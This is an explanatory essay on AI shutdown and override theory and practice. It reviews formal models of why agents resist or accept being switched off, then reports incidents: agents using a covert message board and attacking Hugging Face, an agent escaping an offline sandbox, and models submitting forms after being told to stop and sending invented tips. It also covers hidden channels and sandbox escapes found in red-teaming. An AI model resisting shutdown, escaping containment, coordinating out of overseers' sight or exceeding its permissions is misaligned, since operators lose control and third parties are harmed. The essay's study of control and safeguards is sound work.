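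*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, fixes much of this. The agent evaluates each plan in two imagined cases, one in which the button is pressed and one in which it isn't, and ignores its own influence on which case occurs. The agent then gains nothing from the arm, because the coin still lands tails half the time in the case with no press. Because the agent also plans for the case with a press, it has a reason to build machines that can stop. Carey and Everitt point out in *Human Control* (2023) that the agent still has no reason to keep its operator properly informed.

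### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent has no reason to resist a shutdown, but it also has no reason to want its operator's judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a positive reason to defer to a human. In the game, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human values. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

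Without consulting the human, the robot can expect at best the larger of E[U] and 0. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger in the actual case. The advantage of deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

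For example, suppose U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Deferring yields 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human blocks the action when U is −20.

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, some good actions are lost and some bad ones go ahead. Deferring then yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

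This exceeds 4 only when e is below one third. If the human is less reliable than that, the robot does better by acting at once, even though its only aim is to serve that human.

Confidence also weakens the robot's incentive to defer. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the human's error rate, so it defers only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. If it is certain the action is good, deferring can't improve on acting, and any chance of human error makes deferring worse.

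Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which the human is less likely to be wrong when more is at stake. When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they calculate the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions track the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the off switch were triggered at random. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the toddler an off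 switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers could try to strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then choose worse actions. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss grew with the number of actions available. In their game, the robot can also learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot that could learn about U elsewhere might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

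### When the system's model of human values is wrong

The robot learns from a stop order only if it assigns some probability to its action being harmful. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an ordinary programming error can reduce that probability to zero. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general approach behind the off-switch game, a system tries to serve human preferences that it has to infer.

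In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ and so get 2 or 54. Whatever the human's orders reveal about θ, the faulty robot calculates a higher expected value for the risky action than for the safe one or for shutting down, so it ignores the orders.

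The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so no strategy available to the human makes the robot worth using.

Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown command helps, because the human then orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does something else. This yields 0.9 on average. The problem returns if the robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where the command isn't available. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down instead of working. A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small gain.

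The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applies if the designers have made no mistake about what the human might value. Carey's objection is serious because operators need an off switch most when other precautions have failed. Carey would rather rely on one small verified module than on the system being right about everything it believes about human values. A harness that can remove the office assistant's tools is close to such a module.

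### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that the difficulty does not depend on a particular utility function. He proved three theorems about agents that meet conditions many decision theorists find reasonable. As Thorstad describes it, the first theorem applies to an agent whose preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of a better result, and does not mind if a prospect is replaced by an equally good one. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It cares about what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed, not about whether it interfered with the button.

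The theorem is that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. Thornley's other theorems show that such preferences will be common in agents that can rank any two outcomes, and that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button.

Thornley therefore proposes agents with incomplete preferences, which do not rank some pairs of outcomes, even as equal. Someone who is indifferent between two identical banknotes will choose either one if it comes with an extra cent. But an extra euro a year will probably not settle the choice between law and music for someone who cannot rank the two careers.

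Thornley's agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, it prefers earning more to earning less in a two-hour run, but does not rank any two-hour run against a five-hour one. It therefore has no reason to give anything up for a longer run, even if either run is made slightly better.

Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The training rewarded them for choosing at random between the available lengths and for collecting as many coins as possible within the length they chose. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

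Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers a thousand, the agent chooses each game half the time and collects about 500 coins on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 1,000. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from total coins collected. However, the agent loses performance only when it can change how long it runs. If the firm sets the office assistant's working hours and the assistant can't affect them, it can still do its best within those hours.

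### Shutdown instructability

Even an agent that obeys every shutdown order may be unsafe if it can prevent its operator from giving one. Carey and Everitt therefore include the operator's behaviour in their definition. An agent is shutdown instructable if three conditions hold:

- *Obedience.* If the human requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down. This must hold even in situations where the human would not in fact make the request.
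- *Vigilance.* The agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available to the human, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
- *Caution.* Stopping the agent has an expected value of at least zero for the human.

Without the caution condition, an office assistant would be free to rearrange the firm's files so that only it could find anything. A vigilant manager might then decide not to stop it, because the firm could no longer work without it.

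Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent has an expected value of at least zero for the human. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop and it does. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and the caution condition guarantees that always stopping has an expected value of at least zero.

Carey and Everitt contrast an obedient agent with one that always shuts down when it ought to but doesn't necessarily obey. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user wants, and does the opposite of what the user asked. The user gets the right result but has lost control. If the user's values changed so that they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would still do the opposite of what they asked. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent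 to not obstructing the human under any change of values that leaves the human vigilant.

The definition would be hard to apply directly, because vigilance and caution both refer to what is truly good for the human. If designers could specify that correctly, they could build an agent to pursue it. The definition also allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might still let it run, because the benefits outweigh the harm.

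### Making shutdown the goal

Another group of proposals gives the system the goal of being shut down. Conitzer calls this a shutdown safety valve. The system's primary goal is to shut down, and it does useful work only if it can't. An earlier paper, *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024), describes such a goal as a tripwire, because a system that became able to escape human control would use that ability to shut itself down.

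Conitzer places the system inside two sandboxes, an outer one as strong as the designers can make it and a deliberately weaker inner one. A simple shutdown button lies just outside the inner sandbox. Any ability that would worry the designers should be enough for the system to reach the button. For example, they could set up a web page that triggers a shutdown as soon as the system visits it. A system that gained unrestricted access to the web could then achieve its goal immediately and would have no need to use its access for anything else.

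Conitzer shows informally that, under four assumptions, developers using this method would never create a dangerous system. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to get out of the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system between those levels before they build a dangerous one. That system must immediately press the button, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer considers these assumptions strong and especially doubts that people would stop, since they might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

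A system with this goal can also cause harm so that people will shut it down, which is the behaviour Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid. Goldstein and Robinson consider this less serious than it sounds. Conitzer's easily reached button reduces the incentive to cause harm, but only if the designers have anticipated every dangerous ability. Even if his method works for years, the system may one day find the button and shut itself down after people have come to depend on it.

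### Objections to the theoretical case

Thorstad's doubts about catastrophic cases apply to the theory as well as the experiments. The coffee argument shows that survival helps a system achieve a particular goal. But a system may have many goals, and if one is to respect people's wishes, resisting a stop could set it back overall. A catastrophe would also frustrate many of the goals a system might have. So anyone who predicts resistance in that situation has to specify the system's goals and how it weighs them.

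Soares and colleagues offer a partial reply. They describe a system designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction, which its programmers expect to correct by telling it that they are dissatisfied. But if the system finds that drugs produce the most satisfaction, it has a reason to resist being switched off so it can keep drugging people. A goal that concerns people's welfare doesn't necessarily include obeying them. The example still doesn't show how likely developers are to create such a system.

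Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem leaves out what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A stop request can likewise change an agent's preference. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and it makes continuing an act of disobedience, which an agent might want to avoid apart from its consequences. An agent that wants to avoid disobedience in this way violates Thornley's condition that it cares only about the consequences of its actions.

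The appeal to evidence relies on the same reasoning as the off-switch game, so Carey's objection applies to it too. The faulty robot learns nothing useful from a request because its model can't represent the harm. Thorstad accepts that an agent badly confused about human preferences might resist, but asks for reasons to expect such confusion. Carey's example suggests that a single wrong sign may be enough to cause it. Thorstad's model also assumes that the human acts first, but an agent that foresees a request could act before the human makes it.

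Thornley thinks it is difficult to train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that developers need this specific aversion only if the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. It is reasonable for Thorstad to demand further argument about catastrophes, but a much weaker disposition could cause an ordinary failure to stop.

Thorstad also criticises a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that a trained system is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, however that function ranks situations the training never covered. For each such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can swap the rewards of different states to construct others that favour carrying on. When there are many ways of carrying on, this makes resistance to shutdown very likely. Thorstad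 replies that real systems generalise. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one.

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, show that under certain conditions, an agent that shuts down in one setting will also shut down in similar ones. If every policy close to the best one in a given setting shuts down within N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar setting, policies within half that distance of the best one shut down within N + 1 steps. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave. For models such as language models, Gunter and colleagues give a limit on how fast the chance of shutdown can fall as the inputs change. Neither result guarantees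 shutdown in a very different setting.

### From shutdown to narrowing

Most of this theory is about a button that shuts the system down. When the operator narrows the office assistant's area at noon, the assistant keeps running with its goal and some of its tools, so the results do not automatically apply.

The incentive to resist being stopped also applies to restrictions, though it is usually weaker. Suppose the afternoon is worth 10 units to the assistant with all its tools, 3 with only the file reader and 0 if it is stopped. It would give up as much as 7 units to avoid the restriction and as much as 10 to avoid being stopped. However, a restricted assistant can try to recover those 7 units at any time during the afternoon, whereas a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections, as Carey and Everitt note.

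Suppose the human in the off-switch game can restrict the robot to an area worth 3 instead of switching it off. Acting at once still yields 4, as in the earlier example, while deferring yields 8.6 − 10.2e. The robot therefore defers as long as the human errs less than about 45% of the time, compared with 33% for shutdown. It can tolerate more errors because a mistaken restriction loses less value than a mistaken shutdown.

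But a robot restricted to an area also keeps learning. If the human is wrong one time in ten, an order to stay in the area lowers the robot's estimate of the probability that the action is good from 80% to about 31%. Leaving would then have an expected value of about −10.8, so the robot stays. If files it reads later raise its estimate above 77%, leaving has a higher expected value than staying.

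The result changes if the robot can ask the human to reconsider. If the second decision is as reliable as the first and independent of it, asking is better than leaving unless the robot is more than about 97% sure. This gives a theoretical reason to offer an agent an approved way to report that it is stuck. Offering one also reduced violations in the experiments on shortcuts.

Utility indifference could also be used to restrict an agent. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes it as a switch between any two utility functions, so the second function could reward doing the same work with fewer tools. The agent would still have no reason to influence the switch, but it would also have no reason to ensure that helpers it started before the switch respected the new limits. The designers would also have to define the restricted goal carefully. If it only forbade the agent to make payments itself,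 the agent could persuade an employee to make them.

Thornley's first theorem does not depend on what the button does, so it also applies to a button that narrows the agent's operating area. His proposal is less helpful here, because narrowing the area does not change how long the agent runs. The agent can still prefer a five-hour run with every tool to a five-hour run with only the file reader. Designers might try to remove preferences between operating areas in the same way, but the agent would then have no reason to ask for a tool it needed.

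A system that seeks its own shutdown has no general reason to accept limits on where and how it acts either, and it may resist them if they take away tools that could help it reach the shutdown button. Conitzer also considers promising such a system a shutdown in return for good work. The operator could make staying inside the smaller area a condition of that promise.

Shutdown instructability is easier to adapt. If "narrowed" replaces "shut down" in all three conditions, the proof that the system does no harm on average still works. But obedience now has to last for the rest of the run, and caution requires that the system's actions within its new limits be harmless on average. A harness that removes the payment tool can provide much of the obedience, but it can't make the operator vigilant or guarantee that an assistant with read-only access will accurately report what it has read.

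## What can an override still reach once the system uses outside accounts, machines and other agents?

When the firm ends the office assistant's process at noon, the firm's computer stops running the harness and sending requests to the model. But the bank accepted a batch of payment instructions from the assistant at eleven and will still carry them out at five. Ending the process also doesn't stop anything else the assistant has set up on another machine or asked another system to do. In supervisory control terms, these later events are uncontrollable for the firm unless it has kept some way to disable them.

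How much an override can still stop depends mostly on who controls the accounts and machines involved. Even a perfectly obedient model cannot help with a payment that has already been sent, except perhaps by telling the operator about it.

### An inventory for the office assistant

Suppose that in one morning the assistant has queued twelve payments and scheduled a program that emails price requests to suppliers every night. It has issued an access token, a type of credential, that lets a supplier's ordering system read one of the firm's folders. It has also delegated a price comparison to an agent that another company runs and uploaded a spreadsheet to that company's server. The firm keeps a spare copy of the assistant, including the model, on a rented computer.

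| What remains after noon | What would end it | Who can do that | Whether the effects are reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued payments | cancelling them before the bank releases them | the firm or the bank | yes before release; afterwards the recipient usually has to return the money |
| Nightly program | deleting the schedule and ending any run in progress | whoever administers the machine it runs on | no, for emails already sent |
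| Access token | revoking it at the file store | the file store's administrator | no, for anything the supplier has already read or copied |
| Delegated agent | stopping it and anything it has started | the company that runs it | depends on what it has done |
| Uploaded spreadsheet | deleting it and any backups | the company that owns the server | only if nobody has read or copied it |
| Spare copy of the model | ending its process and deleting the file | the firm, through its rental account, or the hosting company | deletion removes this copy but nothing it has done |

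Cancelling the assistant's payment credential at noon prevents new payment requests, but the bank has already accepted the twelve in the queue. Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, points out in an article on AI "kill switches" that the business has to find out whether each payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. The payment method the assistant chose in the morning affects what the firm can do at noon. If it had used instant transfers, the money would have arrived within seconds and the firm could not have cancelled them.

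Credentials can also keep working after an operator orders them cancelled. Deleting the assistant's copy of a token does not end access if the supplier has another. The service that issued the token has to refuse it, but some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. With such a service, a one-hour token issued at 11:55 works until 12:55. The assistant may also have used one credential to create others, and cancelling the first does not always cancel the rest.

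Delegation can spread a task quickly. If the assistant starts three agents, each of those starts three more, and each of those starts another three, there are 39 agents (3 + 9 + 27) besides the assistant. Stopping the assistant leaves all 39 running unless each agent passes the order on or the firm has a list of them. If some belong to other companies, the firm can only ask those companies to stop them.

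The firm needs this inventory before an emergency, because afterwards the assistant may hold the only copy of the information. If the harness keeps its session record in memory, ending the process erases the list of what to cancel. It is safer for the harness to write every outgoing request to a separate log, along with the payment number, token or agent identifier that came back. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert similarly recommends that firms list all their agents and give each workload an identity, so that they can revoke its access to particular resources.

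The log is incomplete when the assistant acts through a general-purpose tool. If the assistant uses the browser to open an account with an online automation service, the harness may record some clicks and typed text but no entry marked "new account". The firm may not have the password. To end a job scheduled there, the firm would have to discover the account and then persuade the service that the firm is entitled to close it.

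### Cutting the network and the link to the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency wants organisations to be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting network access and communications with model infrastructure. Model infrastructure here means the computers that run the model, which are often separate from those that run the harness.

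Suppose the office assistant's harness runs on the firm's own computer and the model runs on its provider's servers. If the firm blocks the link between them, the assistant can finish the action in progress but cannot choose another. The block also stops any helper agents that use the same link, including any that the firm has forgotten about. An ordinary program that the assistant wrote earlier keeps running because it doesn't need the model.

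Cutting the firm's connection to the outside world has a different effect, as the table shows.

| Started in the morning | End the assistant's process | Cut the link to the model | Cut the firm's network connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own work | stops | stops | stops |
| Separate helper agent at the firm | continues | stops | stops |
| Nightly program on the firm's computer | continues | continues | runs, but its emails cannot leave |
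| Nightly program on a rented computer | continues | continues | continues |
| Payments queued at the bank | continue | continue | continue |

None of these measures reaches the bottom two rows, which require somebody to log in to the rented computer and the bank. That is difficult if the firm has just disconnected its whole office. It would do better to cut off only the machines that run agents, or to keep a separate connection for staff. The NCSC also recommends keeping agents, their supporting systems and the model's servers separate where possible. An operator can then cut one off without shutting down everything else.

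Much of the remaining advice limits how much an agent can leave behind. Infosecurity Magazine lists a distinct identity for each agent, network connections closed by default, and short-lived credentials that cover only the task. The NCSC counts keys, access grants and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the range of systems that a failure could affect. Like the shutdown timer in the Model Spec, expiry works even if nobody remembers the credential. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that expiry ensures agents "don't operate in perpetuity". But it doesn't retrieve files that the credential's holder has already copied.

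An agent's activity should also be easy for outsiders to trace to its operator, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. This helps where the operator's own controls stop working. If the assistant floods a supplier with price requests, the supplier can block them at once, and it can also phone the firm if the requests carry the firm's name.

It may still be unclear who is entitled to stop the agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how responsibility for one agent can be split among the company that made the model, the company that built the system and the organisation that uses it. Each knows things the others don't. The provider can see that the assistant is sending unusual requests but may not know which invoices they concern, while the firm knows the invoices but cannot inspect the provider's servers. Earlier NCSC guidance,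 covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, advises organisations to decide beforehand who can stop an agent, and to revoke its access once a task is done.

That guidance from May 2026 summarises a longer document by the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from ASD's ACSC, suggests that organisations also consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including cutting out processes of little value. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes the agencies urging organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency. As with scheduled mail, the remedy for the office assistant's payments is to hold them in the firm's own queue, though suppliers would be paid a few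 hours later.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident shows how an operator can withdraw access, believe the problem is solved, and lose control again within days.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But in late May an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and several instances of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the next incident, on 5 July, did not know that the board existed and did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication.

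The security team responded to that incident by removing exposed credentials and later rebuilding a shared service that the agents used. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the incident among several warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

The figures for what followed come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The new tests involved tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted the first message on what became the main new board, and more than fifty agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about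 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. That is roughly one every six or seven seconds, too fast for anyone to have supervised the exchange by reading it as it happened.

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and involved about 700 agents. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, and activity on the board dropped late on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many runs ended when they did, so the timing is not evidence that an override worked.

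The earlier response had dealt with particular credentials and one message board. Erasing the board removed what the first agents had written, but it did not prevent the next agents from creating another. Their training, which OpenAI suspects contributed to the incident, had not changed either. An operator in this position has to repair the boundary or stop launching agents until it has done so, because withdrawing only the resources the last group used leaves the next group free to find others.

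Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes an attack by a system of autonomous AI agents. The company had detected the intrusion itself and responded to it earlier that week. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had altered the models and data it offers to the public.

eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that Hugging Face ended the agents' access by closing the weaknesses, removing the intruders, rebuilding the affected systems and replacing the compromised credentials. The company had not yet established which model the agents used, or whether it ran on a provider's servers or the attackers' own, so it had no operator to contact. It could still end the agents' access because it controlled its own credentials and machines,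 but it could not take back the data they had already copied.

OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the activity had died down. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company found out. Its internal investigation had turned up Hugging Face credentials, so it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI published a first statement on 21 July and brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, partly to check the effects on other third parties (OpenAI, 2026).

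Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. Only the account holders and those services could close such accounts or undo what the agents had done with them. By late 2026, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That count covers more than the July incident, and the organisations notified did not necessarily suffer break-ins on the same scale.

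OpenAI's strongest measure on its own side was the one the NCSC recommended that August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters for any work in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Without the model, agents in those clusters could not act any further, whatever boards or credentials they had found. OpenAI restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, but then had to review each workload separately before it could resume. In mid-August, many workloads involving its next model, Astra, were still on hold. A measure this broad doesn't require an inventory, but it also halts much harmless work.

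OpenAI has since redesigned the research environment so that a single compromised workload or service should not give an agent internet access. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the privileges that are permanently available. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists incident response as one of the four main parts of its plan, alongside containment, monitoring and alignment.

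The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, stopped a smaller incident faster. It had deliberately given its agents internet access for a test but hadn't explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do there, and some acted beyond the test's scope. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute ended the tests and quarantined the environments once it detected this. Later the same day, access to the models ended for all users. The institute knew whose agents they were and which models they used, while Hugging Face knew neither when it had to defend itself.

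### Training without the live internet

An operator can keep a system within an override's reach by keeping it away from resources that belong to others. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without access to the live internet. It had already built what it calls an offline world, a large store of saved web pages in which models can practise searching, browsing and using applications. A model had got out of it in a limited way on 20 September, and an automatic stop also failed during that incident. OpenAI paused frontier training for eleven days and resumed on 1 October with stronger containment.

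OpenAI calls offline training the responsible approach given "the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems, and the security of internet infrastructure", according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company considers live internet access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. Its agents still have browsers and coding tools, but may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI plans to keep the policy until improved safeguards justify wider access, and has not said what improvements it would require.

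If an agent in the offline world submits a form, the form goes to a copy of the website on OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI can delete it, restore the earlier state or shut down the whole environment without asking anyone. The operator would then control every act in the third column of the office assistant's table, but only as long as nothing gets past the environment's boundary.

OpenAI tested the boundary by setting teams of agents to look for weaknesses, which used hundreds of billions of tokens according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI reported, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit or hide may still exist. The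 agents did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of isolated machines and hidden channels of communication. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences and now runs such tests continuously. It accepts that future models may discover weaknesses that these ones missed.

The separation is also incomplete. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI says total isolation is not currently feasible because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* relays remarks to Fortune by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that physically disconnecting the data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. He doubts that the added security would justify the cost.

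Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also has reservations about offline training. According to the French engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, it considers complex web research difficult to simulate faithfully offline, and isolating the training infrastructure delicate and expensive. The first objection matters most for agents that work on the web. On a saved page, prices don't change, no new login is required and nobody replies to an email. A model trained only on saved pages may therefore handle these things badly when it first works on the live web, where its mistakes affect other people. Even if both objections are correct, offline training still prevents harm to outside systems while it lasts.

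Anthropic has moved some way in the same direction. On 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, it reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real websites during internal evaluations. In one case, a model submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it. In another, a model sent a police force a tip containing invented information, which was marked as spam and went no further. Stopping the model could not have withdrawn the tip. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company has expanded its restrictions on live access across these evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. The company has also moved some evaluations offline and abandoned others.

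So the two companies agree more about testing than about training. Their products are different because people buy agents to act on the live web. An office assistant can't pay invoices if it can't reach the bank. DIGIT reports that the NCSC recommends a disconnected environment for particularly risky work, with tools and information downloaded beforehand. The firm could partly follow this advice by having the assistant prepare payments from a saved copy of the invoices and having an employee send them. The assistant would then leave behind only drafts, which the firm could delete.

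### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone at once. Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic was responding to the US government's use of export controls to bar it from giving foreigners access. Agents built on either model could then get no more output from it. The measure was crude because it also cut off customers the order did not target, but it didn't require any customer's cooperation.

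A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the model's weights, the numerical values that training produced. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model without contacting the developer. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in eight minutes. The developer can take the file off its website, but this only hinders new downloads. It can also change the licence, but someone would have to enforce the new terms legally against each user. Safety training added to the next version does not change existing copies of the previous one.

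Public weights have an advantage for the office assistant. If the firm runs such a model on its own computer, it can cut the power, delete the file and know that this copy has stopped. No provider can withdraw the model in the middle of a working day. The firm's control over its copy is as strong as its control over the computer, but nobody controls all the copies.

Criminals already benefit from the limited reach of overrides. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, from November 2026, describes automated hacking frameworks that began as legitimate tools for testing security. Attackers often combine them with open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The security company Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 hosts. Commercial providers can close the accounts behind the resold access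 once they find them, but someone has to shut down open models host by host. If the authorities shut down 99% of those hosts, 81 would remain, and anyone with one remaining copy of a model can make more.

The NCSC therefore addresses its advice on these frameworks to potential victims. It recommends measures such as removing unnecessary services from the public internet, limiting how many requests an account can make and planting false credentials that raise an alarm when used. These measures are external enforcement by people who have no authority over the agents. They work against copies whose operators are unknown or hostile, but each organisation has to implement them for itself.

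Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-security company Evoke Security, gave IT Brew the same advice, that firms should control their own agents and keep other people's out. He considers a universal off switch nearly impossible at present and compares it to shutting down the internet globally. In a 2025 paper, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined last-resort measures against an AI system that had escaped all human control. He considered a global internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, and specialised AI that would fight the escaped system. He judged that all three would do great damage or carry serious risks, with no assurance of success.

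An AI system that had copied itself to computers around the world would be hard to stop. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to destroy computers would also take down power grids and hospitals across a region, and copies elsewhere would survive. Shutting down the internet would need cooperation from many governments and network companies, and the disconnected copies could keep running as long as their machines had power. An AI built to hunt the copies would have to enter computers all over the world, most of them without their owners' permission, and its operators would need a reliable way to stop that AI as well.

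## Will the override work when it is needed, and how can operators find out beforehand?

An override can fail even when the operator controls every account and machine involved. It has five steps: someone or something has to detect a problem, decide what to do, send the order, carry it out and confirm that it worked. For example, if the office assistant pays an invoice twice, a monitoring program may detect the duplicate. The office manager then decides to halt payments and clicks a button on the settings page, which sends an order to the harness. The harness removes the payment tool, and the manager confirms with the bank that no new requests are arriving.

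The whole chain is less reliable than its parts. If each of the five steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the override works about 77% of the time. The delays also add up, so a harness that can remove a tool in one second is of little use if nobody gives the order for two hours.

### The incident of 20 September 2026

OpenAI had a delay of this kind in September 2026, while training a model to look things up in an offline collection of saved web pages. The model's task was to find information about a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the model tried other routes and eventually reached a public chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the model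 sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives a timeline of the response. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The last column below shows how many actions an agent would have taken by each point at an illustrative rate of 4 tool calls a minute.

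| Event | Time since the first outside query | Tool calls at 4 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring system raises an alert | 12 minutes | 48 |
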